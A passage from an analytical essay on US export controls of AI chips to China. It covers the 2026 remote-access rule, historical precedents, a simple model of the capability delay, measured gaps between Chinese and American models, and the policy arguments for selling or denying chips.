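Not every Chinese laboratory had made the switch. According to Soha, the newest models tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, about four years after its release. Some of the Hopper chips may have been smuggled H100s. The main alternative was Chinese chips. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories often use them to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones.

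### The rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced its halt, BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The Indian Express quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent had recently made a deal with the American cloud company Oracle, and ByteDance reportedly had access to 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, more than a hundred times the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. Losing this access could matter more to Chinese laboratories than the end of H200 shipments, because remote access gave them newer chips and did not require Beijing to approve imports.

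The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s or 210 B300s, but it still allows useful work. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 750 H100s could complete the main training run for V3 in about five months.

A company could also try to rent from several data centres, each below the limit. Before the rule came out, Tang and Tran reported that experts they consulted thought a threshold would have to be about ten times lower to stop a developer who could split a task among about ten clusters. Ten data centres at the limit would have more than three times the computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, but they would be a poor substitute for a single cluster because DeepSeek's methods relied on fast connections between its servers.

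## Does the history apply to chips for training large models?

The history of earlier controls seems to favour selling old chips. Soviet engineers had IBM computers to study and still took 7 to 11 years to produce their own versions. China needed more than 25 years to get from two purchased airliner engines to a fighter engine in regular service. If AI chips are like those computers and engines, a government can sell older ones without giving much away. The argument runs as follows:

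1. In the past, countries needed years to turn an older generation of a technology into results near the frontier.
2. AI chips resemble the earlier technologies in the respects that caused the delay.
3. Selling older AI chips is therefore safe for years.

The claim that export-controlled technologies take a long time to matter is too sweeping. Pakistan enriched uranium just over two years after Khan came home with Urenco's designs, and Samuel Slater had an American mill running about a year after he arrived. But many of the lags were long, so the argument that AI chips will follow the same pattern depends mostly on whether they resemble the earlier technologies.

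### How AI chips differ from earlier goods

Most of the long delays arose because the buyer had to copy a machine or learn to run it. A laboratory that buys AI chips has to do neither. It needs a building, electricity and engineers who can train models, and China had all of these before the controls began. That is why DeepSeek could release a model near the frontier 14 to 21 months after buying H800s.

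Chinese developers also already use Nvidia's CUDA software, whereas the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The developers lose some of this advantage when they switch to Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the processing power of Nvidia's H100 on paper. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers as saying that it performs only 60 per cent as well in practice.

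Buyers can also pool AI chips far more effectively than earlier buyers could pool computers. Clusters of workstations in the 1990s often gained little beyond about a dozen machines, but laboratories now train single models on more than 100,000 chips. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025, including the top seven, ran mainly on Hopper chips, an older generation. CFR calculated that if four Chinese companies shared three million H200s, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in operation. The US volume cap would have allowed at most one million, but one million split four ways would still have given each company enough chips to come close to matching Colossus.

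A company can even use chips it isn't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there began renting computing power to Chinese customers. None of the earlier cases has a close equivalent. A shipyard that had a propeller cut on a milling machine abroad would still need it shipped back, but a laboratory can train a model in Malaysia and download it.

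The November 2026 rule may close much of this route. It counts "linked data centers" that share a workload as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a developer can't legally avoid the threshold by dividing a training run between sites. It also covers chips already installed abroad. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Enforcement will depend on whether data centres know who owns their customers, which a shell company can hide.

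One difference between AI chips and these earlier technologies favours the seller. A spinning machine could be copied, and a precision grinder could improve a whole industry's output for decades. AI chips don't make more chips, and long before they fail, they meet only a small part of a frontier laboratory's needs. CFR reports that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster big enough for a frontier run today could supply less than a quarter of the computing power needed for one next year. If the seller stops deliveries, the buyer's advantage from the hardware fades within a few years, although the buyer keeps the models it trained and what its engineers learned.

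The history fits chipmaking tools much better than finished chips. China's prototype EUV machine had not made a working chip by late 2025, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* finds that China still depends on foreign suppliers of advanced lithography equipment. Even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that favours selling chips to China, calls coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment "a far more effective way" to slow China's progress (ITIF (2025)). The long lags of the past are therefore a reason to expect controls on tools to work slowly and for a long time, but they are little evidence of how soon a buyer can use a finished chip.

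### A simple model of the delay

For finished chips, quantity matters more than the difficulty of copying. Suppose that the computing power of the leader's largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, and that the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower can then train today what the leader could train d years ago, when the leader's runs were smaller by a factor of gᵈ. Setting gᵈ equal to R gives

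delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower is about 1.4 years behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 5).

IFP's estimates of new American and Chinese computing power in 2026 can stand in for R. They depend on whether American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips don't support. The table gives the delay in years for CFR's growth rate and for fivefold growth.

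| Supply of chips to China in 2026 | US advantage (R) | Delay if g = 4.2 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling, 8-bit | 21 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| No exports or smuggling, 4-bit | 49 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, 8-bit | 1.3–4.0 | 0.2–1.0 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, 4-bit | 2.1–6.7 | 0.5–1.3 | 0.5–1.2 |

On these figures, unrestricted sales would have cut the delay by between one and a little over two years.

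The first chips shorten the delay most because the formula uses logarithms. Each time the follower doubles its computing power, the delay shrinks by the time the frontier takes to double, about six months at CFR's growth rate. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have been about four times China's own output for 2026. The first 250,000 would therefore have doubled the supply and cut the delay by about six months, and the other 750,000 would have cut it by about eight more.

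Faster growth in training runs at the frontier shortens the delay, because the leader was at the follower's present level more recently. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. If it doubles every 10 months, g is only 2.3, and a 21-fold advantage amounts to a delay of 3.7 years rather than 2.1. An electricity shortage that slowed growth in the United States would also lengthen the delay, provided the growth of China's computing power slowed enough to keep the ratio the same.

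The model makes three strong assumptions: both sides use equally good methods, both put the same share of their computing power into their largest training run, and nothing else affects an AI model's quality. Comparing the results with actual Chinese AI models shows how far wrong these assumptions are.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

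For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so they are a fairly good stand-in for Chinese models. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so gaining 8 points would normally take about seven months. The four-month figure is lower because it measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score. After a sudden jump at the frontier, an open model can be far behind in points but only a few months behind in time.

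The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models and the frontier.

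AISI cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April 2026. A later test suggests that open models had not matched them. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

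CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects including mathematics and software development. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, a government body, probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. But DeepSeek also has reasons to overstate the model's performance. It claimed V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5.

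The smallest gap comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analyst found in October 2026 that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and the best American one 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A 3 per cent gap in scores doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese model is, though, and scores on a single test tend to bunch together as models approach the maximum.

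In the most recent estimate, from late November, Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap could grow to nine months (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to eight months, compared with about two years or more in the model without exports.

### Why is the measured lag so short?

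If only computing power mattered, a seven-month lag would mean that Chinese developers had about 40 per cent as much of it as the American leaders. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models put Chinese training runs well below that share.

| Model | Country | First published | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
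| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two and a half years earlier, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher than GPT-4. It was years behind in computing power but about seven months behind in capability, since OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in April 2025. xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. R1 did this well partly because DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before answering.

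Hidden chips therefore can't be the main reason the lag was short in 2025, because they would have allowed Chinese developers to do larger training runs, and the runs were small. The estimates may, however, leave out the computing power used for experiments and for generating training data.

Better methods are a more likely explanation. Researchers publish many of their techniques, and open-weight models reveal others, so a follower can apply current methods to an older level of computing power. If better methods multiply the value of each operation by a factor of a every year, and the follower learns them at once, the delay becomes

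ln(R) ÷ ln(g × a)

With g = 4.2 and an illustrative a = 3, IFP's ratios of 21 and 49 give 1.2 and 1.5 years instead of 2.1 and 2.7. Shared methods could therefore account for much of the difference, though not all of it.

Some of the rest probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It spares the follower much of the trial and error that the leader went through. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse to help with such attacks, because refusals give a distiller nothing useful to copy. A follower that depends on distillation will find it hard to overtake the leader, and the leader can try to block the practice. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the gap may widen.

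Extra hardware probably mattered more in 2026 than in 2025. IFP's ratios cover only chips produced in 2026, but Chinese companies already owned large numbers of Nvidia chips and were renting others. CFR reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models released since April 2026 suggest that their developers had access to hardware the ratios leave out.

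National totals may also be the wrong comparison, because no laboratory trains a model with a whole country's chips. If six American developers shared the American total equally and two Chinese developers shared the Chinese one, the American advantage per developer would fall from 21 times to 7 times, and the delay from 2.1 years to 1.4. But China's computing power may be just as widely spread, since Mint reports that the country has over 1,100 language models.

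The largest training run matters less than it used to. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. The share for pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. Post-training produces a growing share of the gains at the frontier, so a follower that has enough chips for one large pre-training run may still have too few to keep up.

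The short lag in 2026 also reflects chips made in earlier years, since most chips made in 2026 will get much of their use in 2027 or later. If the American advantage in new chips is as large as IFP estimates and access to rented chips shrinks, the lag should start to grow. If it stays at around half a year, computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

### Selling older chips to keep buyers dependent

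President Trump said the H200 sales would protect national security, create American jobs and keep America's lead in AI, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia called the decision a "thoughtful balance". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had apparently concluded that sales could slow China's push for its own chips.

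ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* makes the economic case in more detail, arguing that chipmakers need large markets to pay for research, so sales to China help American companies and take customers from Chinese ones. ITIF admits that China won't depend on American chips forever. It would ban all chip sales to organisations that threaten US security and make other Chinese buyers wait 6 or 12 months for each new chip. ITIF partly agrees with the administration but opposes charging companies a share of their export revenue.

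A one-year waiting period would hold Chinese companies back less than their smaller budgets would. At the average rate of progress, a buyer of year-old chips pays about 40 per cent more for the same performance, while CFR reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Together, these differences would let American companies buy about 10 times as much computing performance, which amounts to a delay of 1.6 years for Chinese companies at CFR's growth rate. But Chinese companies would probably invest more if they could buy better chips, which would shorten the delay.

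IFP's main objection is that sales would not create dependence. China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so imports add to the supply without replacing Chinese chips, and Beijing can protect its chipmakers by requiring companies to buy from them. Events in 2026 mostly supported this, as Beijing limited H200 imports and Chinese companies kept ordering domestic chips.

Supporters of sales also disagree about how good Chinese chips are. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, which opposes the sales, notes that some supporters consider Chinese chips already as good as American ones. If that were true, Chinese companies would have little reason to stay dependent on American chips.

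The most commonly cited precedent is Huawei, which the United States cut off from American technology in 2019. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that denying China chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Elsewhere, Brookings calls the products that helped Huawei recover "fully competitive". The case is partly comparable because it involves the same company and chipmaker as China's AI chips. But Huawei's 7 nm phone chip came five years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips, and its successors still used much more power than their rivals. A large AI data centre also needs hundreds of thousands of advanced processors, compared with one in a phone.

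The Soviet Ryad computers are a better precedent for dependence itself. By copying IBM, the Soviet bloc committed itself to a foreign product line that kept advancing. But Soviet leaders chose that path, whereas Chinese leaders have read the American argument and are trying to avoid such dependence.

### Denying chips to preserve the American lead

IFP and CFR want to keep the H200 from China because of how much computing power it would add. CFR compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's, using assumptions that favour Huawei. It doubled the highest public estimate of Huawei's production in 2025, to 800,000 chips, and assumed two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Three million imported H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could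 produce domestically in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. CFR adds that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its greatest constraint.

Some people in the industry also want a larger lead for the sake of safety. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China will make any lead seem too small.

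The main difficulty for this position is that the measured lag is short. If the United States has more than 20 times as much new computing power and its models are only half a year ahead, each extra chip appears to add little to its lead. IFP would answer that besides training the best model, computing power determines how many customers a country's companies can serve, how many AI agents they can run, and how many experiments their researchers can do.

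CFR also predicted Chinese behaviour poorly. It wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", perhaps to win approval for better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing held back most of those too. This weakens the practical case against sales, because far fewer chips arrived than CFR feared, but it doesn't show that larger numbers would have been harmless.

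IFP and CFR rely mostly on recent history. They cite SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nm and the roughly four years that laboratories have spent training frontier models on each Nvidia generation. Both are fair comparisons because they concern the same industry and nearly the same products. The Cold War supercomputer controls, which worked until ordinary computers became just as fast, are a useful older example. China has no widely available substitute for Nvidia's chips yet, but it will have one if Huawei and its suppliers can make accelerators in large numbers.

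### Treating controls as a temporary delay

Others think that controls delay a rival briefly at most, and that the leader's own investment matters more. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the sceptical case. It reports that smuggled chips were on open sale in Shenzhen and argues that controls will not hold back Chinese innovation in the long run. It, too, uses Huawei after 2019 as its example.

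Supporters of denial can accept most of this. Every control is temporary, but five years is a long time in an industry where frontier training runs grow more than fourfold a year. Sceptics need to show that the delay is too short to be useful or that the controls speed up Chinese work more than they slow it. Huawei's recovery shows neither, because no one knows what the company would have built if it had kept access to TSMC.

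Del Sozzo and colleagues support this view with an older example, Britain's textile bans, but the bans are a poor match for AI chips. Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines from memory with the help of local craftsmen, but no engineer could rebuild an ASML lithography machine that way, because it depends on thousands of suppliers. The bans are a better match for training methods, which researchers can carry in their heads as Slater did. But Slater left Britain, while research cited by Qian found that 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

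The evidence that investment matters is stronger. In 2025, Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the total processing performance of its best export chip. On a logarithmic scale, the October 2023 rule accounts for 60 per cent of that gap, and two years of Nvidia's progress account for the other 40 per cent. If the threshold had stayed fixed and Nvidia had kept up that pace, its progress would have accounted for more than half of the gap by 2027.
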